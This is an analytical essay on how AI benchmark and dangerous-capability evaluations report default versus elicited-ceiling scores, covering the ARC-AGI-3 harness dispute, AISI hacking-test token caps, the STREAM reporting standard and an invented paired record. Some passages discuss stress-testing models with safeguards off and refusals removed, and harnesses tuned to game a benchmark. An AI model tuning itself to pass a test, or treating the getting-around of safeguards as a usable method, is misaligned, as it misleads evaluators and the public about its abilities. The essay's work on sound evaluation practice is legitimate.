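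The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Several of the enhancements in the review, including step-by-step reasoning, tool use and training on instructions, have since become ordinary features of leading models, so evaluators can no longer get the same gain by adding them. METR saw signs of this in its early study of GPT-4. OpenAI's own training after the initial stage had raised the success rate on METR's tasks from about 5% to about 30%. METR's better tools, prompts and selection of actions raised it to 38%, a further gain that was not statistically significant. The 2023 figure is good evidence that a model of that period, tested without enhancements, could look much weaker than it was, but it is little help in estimating how far a current model's ceiling lies above its default.

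### The objection from effort and ordinary use

A ceiling published alone doesn't show the resources needed to reach it. One agent in the 2023 review improved performance on a programming test as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would, but it cost about 80 times as much to run. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes AISI's work, makes the related point that a pass rate doesn't show how much each extra unit of engineering effort would add.

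A ceiling can also mislead people about ordinary use. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic provides weaker evidence in a passage that Ftrain quotes, which contrasts METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the length of turns in Claude Code, 99.9% of which lasted less than about 42 minutes. METR's figure measures how long a task would take a human, and Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly.

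Supporters of reporting the highest score reply that assessments of danger should consider attackers rather than ordinary users. An attacker can throw away bad code and try again, and one success may be enough. METR's report and the international network's records can document the effort spent reaching the highest score.

The reply works for the ordinary user but only partly for effort. METR's protocol adjusts a model's score for what several more months of elicitation might add, which nobody can estimate without knowing how much elicitation has already raised the score. AISI's checklist requires a baseline for every experiment. Evaluators who follow either procedure properly will therefore have recorded lower scores as well as the ceiling. If they publish only the ceiling, readers cannot check the safety margin.

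## The case for reporting a default, and the dispute over what the default is

Some people want evaluators to report a default score to compare models, since if two models are tested under the same conditions, a difference between their scores should come from the models. Others want a default score because it should predict what a customer will get from the product.

Comparing models and predicting ordinary use call for different setups. To compare models, evaluators would naturally use one plain harness for all of them. To predict ordinary use, they would test each model as its maker deploys it, including the maker's methods for handling long conversations. In July 2026, OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed in public about which setup to use for ARC-AGI-3. The choice changed one model's score on the same games by a factor of nearly three.

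### Why ARC Prize gave every model the same plain setup

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions. On each turn the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and chooses one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. It has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score depends on the number of moves as well as on winning. For each level the model completes, it earns

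(h / a)²

where h is a baseline number of moves taken from human testers and a is the number the model took, with a cap slightly above human efficiency. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones. A total of 36% therefore doesn't mean that the model won 36% of the games.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize reserves 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models through their makers' APIs (the interfaces that let outside software use a model) and the other 55 for a competition. Official scores come from the semi-private games.

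ARC Prize wants those scores to show how well a model copes with a problem that nobody prepared it for. Developers could defeat this purpose by training on the public games or tuning a harness to them. To show how little a public-game score proves, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% by replaying human moves. Developers could also prepare for this type of game in general, by training on thousands of similar games or writing strategies for ARC-AGI-3 into the harness. That might raise scores on hidden games too, but the model would be no better at anything else, and the score would partly measure the ingenuity of the harness's developers.

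ARC Prize therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game and should try to win, and that its entire reply would be carried to the next turn. ARC Prize compared this to a person walking into its testing center for the first time, with no briefing or outside tools. The best model at launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

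These official runs used a harness in the usual sense of the word, although the paper describes them as using none. Software had to show the model each grid, carry its replies forward and select what to drop when the history grew too long. The July dispute was about those last two jobs.

ARC Prize also had experimental evidence for its rule. It hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that gains on games the designers have seen do not carry over to games they haven't. The example doesn't quite support that, since neither game is among the three the paper names as the researchers' targets. It does show that a harness can greatly raise a model's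 score on one game and leave it unchanged on another, which is reason enough to keep harness scores separate from official ones.

ARC Prize still wanted people to work on harnesses, and it expected the best general ideas to end up inside the models. Step-by-step reasoning, for instance, began as a technique for prompting GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. ARC Prize set up a separate community leaderboard for such work and warned readers not to treat the results as evidence of progress towards human-level general intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* requires submissions to be general-purpose and reproducible, but ARC Prize normally doesn't check the scores.

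By the end of July 2026, three entries had scored at least 99% on the public games, at costs between $400 and about $3,000. ARC Prize's own attempt in May scored 5.2% for $2,912, using an adapted agent harness called OpenClaw that had memory and could run code. The attempts were not matched for model or date, so the spread is only a rough sign of how much harness design matters.

### Symbolica's 36% on the public games

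The rule was first challenged almost immediately, when the AI company Symbolica reported in *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Opus 4.6 had scored 36.08% with the company's Agentica software. The model completed 113 of 182 levels but only 7 of the 25 games. The run cost $1,005, while a run of the same model without Agentica cost $8,900 and scored 0.25%.

Symbolica called its score unverified and labelled all the results in its chart as coming from the public games, so its comparison seems to be like for like as far as the games go. Comparing the 36% with the official 0.50% would not be. Scores on individual games ranged from 97.6% down to 0.22% on BP35, the game on which the Duke harness had made no difference.

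Commenters in the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* then argued about whether the harness was general. The user lairv noted that the result couldn't qualify for the official leaderboard, but relayed the company's claim that its harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. A former Agentica developer, who had not worked on the ARC-AGI-3 project, answered that the toolkit itself was general. Any harness has to tell the model what its tools do and how best to use them, and in a game-playing application those instructions will be about the game.

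Both descriptions can be accurate. Agentica may be general software, but the prompts written for this run contained advice about the test, and ARC Prize's objection applies to those prompts.

Another user, falcor84, argued in the same discussion that ARC Prize didn't need to exclude harnesses, because an overfitted one would do badly on the hidden games. Testing on hidden games would expose a harness tuned to particular public games. It would be much less effective against one tuned to this type of game, because the hidden games share the same grid, controls and scoring rule. A third user, krackers, complained that ARC Prize had never defined which harnesses were valid, and the July dispute showed that the complaint was fair.

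### A fixed budget for hacking tests

AISI also uses a shared, modest setup, but mainly to track progress over time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it gives every model a simple harness and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. It estimates time horizons like METR's, but for hacking tasks and at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes of a human expert's work.

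AISI deliberately set this cap low and says the results understate what the models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on company networks, and thinks performance would probably keep improving with more. But when AISI removed the cap from the shorter tasks, models succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate a time horizon. A test that the best models nearly always pass cannot show how much they differ. With the cap in place, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, its estimate was eight months.

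However, AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, so an equal cap probably conceals more of a new model's ability than of an old one's. The trend under larger budgets may therefore be steeper than the published one.

The cap also no longer keeps the scores of the strongest models in the study within a measurable range. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 always completed five of them, and it completed the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Lowering the cap further would fix this but prevent comparison with earlier models, so AISI is developing harder tests.

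This is the most defensible version of the shared setup, because AISI states the budget, explains why it chose it and warns that the figure is too low. A government can use this test to judge how fast the field is moving, with some allowance for the bias against newer models, but an evaluator who wanted to know what a determined attacker could do would need a different one.

### The July 2026 dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

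OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's official leaderboard, up from 0.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* still called the figure "scandalous" and treated it as a fact about the model. The score also puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had completed Pokémon FireRed and solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. On 29 July the company published its explanation, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

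GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before it replies. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every move. Suppose the model works out on its fifth move that a certain key rotates a block, and plans to check whether the rotation opens a path. If its reply contains little more than the key press, on the sixth move it can see the key press but not the conclusion or the plan. It has to work out the game again from the record of moves and any brief notes in its replies.

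The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, a method called rolling truncation. In a long game, the model could lose the early moves that had revealed how the controls worked. OpenAI added that truncation leaves the model with a nearly full context window much of the time, which can slightly reduce performance.

OpenAI ran the games again with two of its API settings turned on. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning available to it on later turns. Compaction summarizes a conversation that has grown too long, whereas truncation deletes the oldest part. OpenAI set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of characters, but says this makes little difference because nearly all the text is grids in which each character is one token.

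| GPT-5.6 Sol's setup | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | Public | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3% |
| Official harness | Semi-private | 7.8% |

Comparing 13.3% with 38.3% isolates the effect of the setup, since both scores come from the public games. The often-quoted 7.8% comes from different games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set it beside the 38.3%, which makes a threefold gain look fivefold. The article also compared the 38.3% with the official 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but this doesn't establish which model was better, because both the games and the settings differed.

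The difference between the sets is hard to correct for. The March paper says the public games are materially easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores with the official harness fit the March paper's description.

The score depends on wasted moves as well as levels completed, so a tripled score doesn't mean that the model completed three times as many levels. A model that keeps having to rediscover the rules wastes moves, and the scoring rule squares the penalty for them. But some of the gain certainly came from completing more levels. In one game where no leading model had solved any level beyond the first with the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the new settings. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public set. Its headline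 comparison changed both settings together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The model also used about a sixth as many output tokens as before, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn. The 38.3% is therefore hard to dismiss as a ceiling reached through extra computation. OpenAI argued that the higher score was the proper default. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product. It advised anyone comparing models to rely on evaluations that use the same settings.

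ARC Prize replied that it used a standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. Chollet was more accommodating. He would still prohibit any harness that was built for the benchmark or that gave the model information about its format, but he accepted general-purpose API settings if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every API user could switch them on. Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions, and The Decoder took Chollet's position as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if providers use different settings, but thought it acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

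### How a shared setup can handicap one design

The official harness gave every model the same prompt and limits, but it preserved a model's theories between moves only if the model wrote them in its visible reply. Models trained to reason privately and answer briefly therefore lost theirs. The comparison with a newcomer at the testing center also fails here, because a person doesn't forget what they were thinking after every move.

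In March, ARC Prize had taken the 97.1% on TR87 as evidence that the API format didn't limit the models. That inference is weak for memory, because a well-designed harness can supply the memory that a plain setup discards. Success with such a harness therefore doesn't rule out that the plain setup limited the models.

The handicap may also have affected ARC Prize's explanations of why models failed. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models. It concludes that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory with too much confidence, while GPT-5.5 "failed to compress" what it saw into any theory. In one game GPT-5.5 named the correct idea, a mirror effect, but kept going back to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A model that loses its reasoning after each move might well behave like this, but the explanation is unproven,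 because OpenAI's published experiment used GPT-5.6 Sol, and ARC Prize had examined GPT-5.5 in a special mode that asked it to describe its thinking more explicitly.

The plain setup has a reasonable defense. The prompt states that the reply will be carried forward, so a capable model could write itself good notes. ARC Prize still believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the shared harness, recorded rules, coordinates and plans in a dense shorthand of its own. A harness can also succeed while deleting old messages. The Duck, a prize-winning harness that ARC Prize describes, deliberately keeps only the system prompt and recent history.

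The plain setup therefore does measure whether a model can play well when it has to decide for itself what to write down. But most readers would understand the score as a measure of the model's broader ability to learn an unfamiliar game.

Test designers also have their own interests. On LessWrong, *momom2's shortform* suggests that ARC Prize may have refused harnesses because it didn't want its benchmark to become obsolete. There is no direct evidence for that, and ARC Prize's stated reasons are good enough without it. But a strict default keeps a test looking unsolved for longer, so choosing a minimal setup isn't automatically neutral.

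### Letting the maker define the test

Testing a model as its maker deploys it requires choosing which deployment to test. OpenAI offers both an older interface, Chat Completions, and the newer Responses API, which it recommends. A developer who still uses the older one may get something closer to the 13.3% than the 38.3%. Codex users can give the model abilities that OpenAI left out of its ARC-AGI-3 runs, such as operating a computer. The 38.3% came from a sensible selection of features that OpenAI made from its own products.

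The maker also chooses when to look for a fault. OpenAI investigated this harness because the score was surprisingly low, and it says it had found the same fault behind low scores on another public benchmark. A company has little reason to look as hard for a setting that makes its score too high. Even if every correction is justified, corrections prompted by low scores will tend to push scores up. A similar preference affects what companies advertise. ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with both kinds of harness, and OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score achieved with its own context features, according to an EconoTimes report of October 2026.

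If each company uses its own software to manage long conversations, a gap between two models may come from that software rather than the models. This doesn't matter to a customer buying the whole package, but it does to a researcher who wants to know which model learns faster. A company's own setup also doesn't reliably give its model the higher score. In METR's comparison of coding harnesses, GPT-5 usually scored worse with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's plain alternative.

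Chollet's conditions rule out prompts full of advice about the benchmark, and by the same logic they would rule out a specially prepared model that customers can't use, like the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on LMArena. But many general setups remain, and the conditions don't determine which one is the default. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that result for Claude Opus 5, whose official score was about 30%. Strands, which makes software for building agents, describes its harness as the same minimal one that developers use in their products. If that is right, the harness is both general and widely available, yet few people would call 99.95% the default score of Opus 5.

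According to Noqta's summary, ARC Prize held in July that an entry on the main leaderboard should consist of a model and its reasoning settings, without a full harness such as Codex or Claude Code. This puts the boundary at the API, so anything that happens on the maker's side counts as part of the model, and anything the tester's software adds counts as assistance. The boundary is easy to apply, but the same technique can fall on either side of it. Summarizing the early part of a game counts as a harness when a tester's program does it, but as a setting when OpenAI's API does it. ARC Prize predicted in March that good harness ideas would move behind the API, and each time one does, the default score can rise without any change to the model's weights. ARC Prize now reports results from both its standard harness and the provider's own context features.

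## The case for two separately labelled records

A customer choosing a model needs to know how well it performs in ordinary use, while a government worried about attackers needs to know the most it can do. Neither number can be worked out from the other. A model with a ceiling of 90% might score 85% or 20% in ordinary use. The government would be equally worried in both cases, but the customer would want only the one that scores 85%. The simplest way to serve both is to test the model both ways and publish both results, with labels that keep people from confusing them.

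Reporting both scores also shows the elicitation gap, which is the difference between them. A small gap suggests that the extra elicitation work achieved little on this test. A large gap is a warning that outsiders who build a better setup may get much more out of the model than its ordinary users do.

Evaluators who follow METR's or AISI's procedures already have a lower score on file, so publishing a second record costs them almost nothing. Other evaluators would have to pay for more runs.

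### ARC Prize's two harnesses

ARC Prize adopted a version of this approach in September 2026, after a July dispute with OpenAI over the right setup for ARC-AGI-3. It tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and promised to report both kinds of result in future, clearly labelled. The Standard harness is the shared minimal setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses context features designed by the model's maker, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

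ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to find out how models compare under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model does with its maker's own features. It ran Astra at six reasoning settings with each, on the semi-private games (costs are rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
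|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Either set of scores would be misleading alone. Changing the reasoning setting moves the score by at most 3.2 points with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness the score falls from 62.7% at the maximum setting to 17.5% at low. A developer who saw only the Provider Adapter scores might choose the low setting, which would be a bad mistake if their software discarded the model's reasoning after every step.

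Under the Standard harness, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately reasons more in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. Chance may also have contributed. According to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, each score comes from a single run, so there is no measure of uncertainty. Without one, we can't read much into the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% either. OpenAI advertised the 99.9%, although the draft it had sent to journalists gave 98.6%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

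The higher-scoring harness also cost less at every reasoning setting. In the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. Within each harness, the maximum reasoning setting cost the least, presumably because a model that understands a game sooner needs fewer turns to finish it. Evaluators therefore have to state what they changed between the two records, because it would be wrong to label them "low effort" and "high effort" or to assume that a ceiling is the default with more money spent on it.

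Publishing both records can still be expensive. The twelve Astra runs cost about $359,000, and the Provider Adapter runs accounted for a third of that. ARC Prize's policy limits a run on the semi-private games to $10,000, and all twelve runs exceeded that limit.

### A third harness needed a third label

The Standard and Provider Adapter results correspond only roughly to a default and a ceiling. OpenAI would call the Provider Adapter the default, as it argued in July. The Provider Adapter result isn't the ceiling, because ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness that let the model write and run its own programs.

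Astra used this to build a set of tools for each game. In one maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program for navigation, then others for combat and for predicting the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize gave no score for these runs. It noted that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so PRO-LONG's results reflect the combined performance of the model and its tools.

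ARC Prize was right not to put PRO-LONG under the Provider Adapter label. The Provider Adapter changes what Astra can remember, while PRO-LONG also changes what it can do. ARC-AGI-3 therefore needs at least three labels, and the community leaderboard adds a fourth kind of result. Two records are enough when evaluators have two questions, such as what a customer will get and what an attacker could achieve, but they are not enough to classify every setup somebody might try.

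### What the STREAM standard asks for

An existing reporting standard covers most of what a paired record would contain. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reports on tests of chemical and biological abilities, and suggest they would be easy to extend to other fields. Outsiders can use the criteria to grade a developer's report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies them to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a bad test can get full marks if the developer describes it thoroughly.

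Three of the criteria concern elicitation. Developers must state which version of the model they tested and whether it was the released version. They must also state which safeguards were active and whether anyone tried to get around them. Finally, they must list their elicitation methods, including prompts, tools, harness, sampling and any fine-tuning. For full credit, they must also give details such as the token limit and the fine-tuning data.

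Another three concern results. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative scores in most cases, because the mean describes typical behavior and the maximum usually reveals the most worrying output. They also ask for a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. The last of these criteria, which covers alternative conditions such as different safeguards or tools, comes closest to requiring paired records. The example they give for an invented model is in effect a paired record with an extra row:

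| Setup | Mean score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | 68.8% |
| Additional scaffolding | 52.6% | 71.2% |
| Additional scaffolding, larger limits, best of five answers | 63.7% | 81.9% |

The example also shows why reporting a mean and a maximum is no substitute for reporting a default and a ceiling. The best run with the standard setup scored 68.8%, above the 63.7% average with the strongest setup. Anyone who compared those two figures would conclude that elicitation had made the model worse. The maximum of several runs reflects favorable chance variation under one setup, while an elicited ceiling comes from improving the setup. A paired record should therefore use the same statistic for the default and the ceiling.

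STREAM does not require a pair of scores. A developer who tested only one setup can still get full credit by saying so and explaining why. Supporters of paired records would have to make testing a second setup compulsory. They could keep STREAM's rule that only information in the report itself counts, so a developer couldn't meet the standard by leaving one of the two scores in a separate document.

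McCaslin and colleagues also warn against assuming that a model will score higher with its safeguards off. On two chemical and biological tests, OpenAI's o1 did better with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removed its refusals had damaged other abilities. Evaluators may therefore need to test both versions to learn which one belongs in the ceiling record.

### A specimen record

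Suppose evaluators test an invented model, Marten 3, on 200 tasks that require it to exploit a flaw in a program. A paired record might look like this:

| | Default | Elicited ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Marten 3, public release | Marten 3, research version |
| Safeguards | On; model refused 31 tasks | Off; no refusals |
| Harness | Evaluators' plain harness | Custom harness, tuned on 60 separate tasks |
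| Tools | Command line | Command line, debugger, code search |
| Reasoning setting | Medium | Maximum |
| Token budget per attempt | 2 million | 20 million |
| Attempts per task | 1 | Up to 10 |
| Selection | None | First attempt that passes an automatic check of the exploit |
| Fine-tuning for the test | None | None |
| Preparation | None | Six weeks of one engineer's time |
| Cost of the run | $600 | $18,000 |
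| Tasks solved | 84 of 200 | 134 of 200 |
| Score (95% confidence interval) | 42% (35% to 49%) | 67% (60% to 74%) |

**Elicitation gap:** 25 points (95% confidence interval 18 to 32).

The interval for the gap needs more information than the two scores provide, because both runs used the same tasks. Let b be the number of tasks that the model solved only in the ceiling run, c the number it solved only in the default run, and n the total. The gap and its standard error are

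gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If b is 56 and c is 6, the gap is 25 points and the standard error is about 3.5 points, which gives a margin of 6.9 points either way. A reader who had only the two scores, and treated them as coming from unrelated sets of tasks, would get a margin of 9.4 points. Evaluators should therefore publish the results for each task, or at least b and c. The margin accounts only for the limited number of tasks, not for the possibility that better engineers would have reached a higher ceiling.

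The record doesn't show which of the many changes produced the 25 points. An extra run can partly answer this, as in McCaslin and colleagues' example. If Marten 3 scores 51% when the evaluators switch to the safeguards-off version and leave everything else at the default, refusals probably account for about nine points. The other 16 come from the remaining changes together. This breakdown is useful to a government because an attacker who gets past the safeguards gains the nine points without building anything.

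### Will people quote only the higher number?

The launch of GPT-6 Astra gives this objection considerable support. OpenAI printed the 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both obtained with the official harness. It disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used a different harness but didn't give the 62.7%. On the same page, it quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, saying that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, but didn't mention that this result came from the Provider Adapter.

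News outlets then repeated the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8%, and TNW later acknowledged that it had done so too. That comparison makes Astra's score look about thirteen times as high as Sol's. When both use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, so Astra's score is about eight times as high.

Even ARC Prize does not label its scores by harness everywhere. Its leaderboard page explains the two harnesses, but *Results*, its index of models, gives each model one ARC-AGI-3 score without naming the harness. The same column lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%. By late November 2026, six entries in that column were above 96%, so readers would have learned more from a second column of Standard scores.

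Some writers did report both scores. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, put the lower score first in his headline and mentioned the near-perfect result after it. Willison gave both scores with their costs.

Publishing a single number wouldn't have solved the problem. If ARC Prize had published only the Standard score, OpenAI could still have advertised a result from its own harness, as it did in July. Publishing only the Provider Adapter score would have left TNW without another score to correct its story. A better remedy is to make it harder to quote a score without its label. Evaluators can print both scores in the same table cell and leave a gap where a rival has no matching result. ARC Prize already lets companies display its "Verified" badge only beside verified scores, and it could also require them to name the harness.

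OpenAI reported another test on the same page much better. It said that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, in a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. The corresponding scores for GPT-5.6 Sol were 55.9% and 68.7%. OpenAI used the single-attempt scores in its table.

### Is the boundary arbitrary?

The line between default and elicited behavior moves as products change. When OpenAI released Astra, it added a Codex feature that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work after its context window fills up. Users had to switch the feature on, but OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. Using it in an evaluation on launch day would have meant adding assistance, but a month or two later it would have been part of the ordinary product.

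This is a reason to date each record and name the software version, but not to give up on labels. Evaluators who write down their definition of the default before testing can apply it to every model, even if another definition would have been just as sensible.

Results that combine several models or runs are harder to classify. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, first ran the public games with Claude Opus 4.8. They then used a different model, Fable 5, to rerun every game that had scored below 80, and kept the higher score for each game. The resulting 99% is a ceiling for their harness with both models, but it doesn't belong in the record of either model alone.

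Such cases show a weakness in the ceiling label, which could apply to both Zeng and colleagues' result and a PRO-LONG run even though they differ in their tools and the number of models. Default records can support a comparison between models if evaluators gave each one the same setup, but ceilings usually can't, because the higher one may only reflect the work of better engineers. It is safer to read a ceiling as evidence about one model together with the settings that produced the result.

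### Publishing a dangerous ceiling without its method

A full record of how evaluators reached a high score on a test of hacking or biological weapons could help someone repeat the method. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a conference of more than 100 participants, says that countries and companies would often benefit from telling each other about a dangerous capability, but that methods for bringing out more of it "could be sensitive to share".

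McCaslin and colleagues would let developers leave sensitive details out of the public report if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body. For Marten 3, the evaluators could withhold the design of the custom harness but still publish the score, the number of attempts and the cost. The outside body would read the full method and state whether the elicitation was thorough.

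If evaluators withhold the elicitation method, readers cannot repeat the test or see whether the gain came from a simple trick. Publishing the score and cost can still help an attacker, who might learn, for example, that $18,000 and six weeks of work took a model from 42% to 67%, and see that the effort is affordable. In the worst cases, evaluators might have to keep the cost or even the exact score private as well.

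STREAM lets developers protect proprietary methods as well as dangerous ones, so a company could also abuse the exception to hide a weak or unfair test. The outside body can prevent this only if it has the time and expertise to check the work. For a test like ARC-AGI-3, where a better harness only helps a model win puzzle games, developers have no safety reason to withhold the method.

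## The case for reporting a curve instead of categories

A paired record gives two points from what is usually a continuous range. The invented model Marten 3 was given 2 million tokens per attempt for its default score and 20 million for its ceiling. The evaluators could equally have picked 1 million and 50 million, which would probably have changed the elicitation gap. Supporters of curves want evaluators to publish the model's score at every budget up to the largest one they tested.

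AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting a curve, especially for tests on which performance may still be rising. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown also calls for curves, and says companies' plans for handling dangerous models should allow for heavy but realistic spending. But METR (2026), in a review of ways to summarize a model's ability, accepts a single score at a reasonable budget if spending more barely changes the result. Experiments are needed to find out which tests meet that condition, and the main one so far is the June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues at AISI.

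### How the June 2026 study built its curves

The study tested three generations of Anthropic's Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series on five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by doctors. McFadyen and colleagues added existing AISI data from two hacking evaluations, one a suite of 71 short exercises and the other a long simulated attack on a company network.

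All six models used the same plain harness, with three features that let them spend far more tokens than usual. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. Compaction started once a conversation passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers, although the run ended if it kept submitting the same one. In one condition, the model received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Each model ran each task five times per condition.

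To draw the curve, let s be a run's final score, which on most of the benchmarks is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 if none was. Let κ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The run's score at budget t is

S(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the benchmark's curve is the average of S(t) over all runs. Suppose a model solves a task after 0.4 million tokens in one run, 2 million in another and 7 million in a third, and fails in the other two. The curve stands at 20% for a budget of 1 million, 40% for 5 million and 60% for 10 million.

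McFadyen and colleagues also measured how fast each curve was still growing at the budget limit, or cap:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the height of the curve in percentage points. The formula for g scales the gain from the last doubling of the budget to a tenfold increase. If the last doubling raised the score from 60% to 61.5%, g is 1.5/0.301, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. They treated any g below 1 point as a plateau, but this threshold is a convention, and the curve could still rise at larger budgets.

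### Where more tokens helped

Raising budgets above those other evaluators typically use produced very uneven gains. Some budgets grew much more than others, so the last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
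| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench probably has room for further gains, although McFadyen and colleagues describe both software tests as having little left to gain. Its budget grew by only 37%, and all six models were still improving at the cap. HealthBench is the clear case of a flat curve, because its budget grew more than 600-fold and every model had levelled off before the typical limit.

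The measured gain from using more tokens depends as much on the starting point as on the end point. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%. The gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points are smaller because they start from 7.3 and 16 million tokens, when the models had already solved most of what they would solve. Readers could see this if they had the whole curve.

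The averages also hide large differences between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while the later ones mostly kept improving, though this is based on only twelve problems.

Readers usually can't tell where a published score lies on the curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 earlier sources, including company announcements and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token budget.

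### Why a low cap costs newer models more

A token cap removes only the successes that come late in a run. It has little effect on an older model that either solves a task quickly or never solves it, but it affects a newer model more, because the harder tasks that model can solve tend to take more tokens.

For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. Very roughly, a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A cap of a few million tokens therefore cuts off the long tasks first, and only the newer models had much chance of finishing those.

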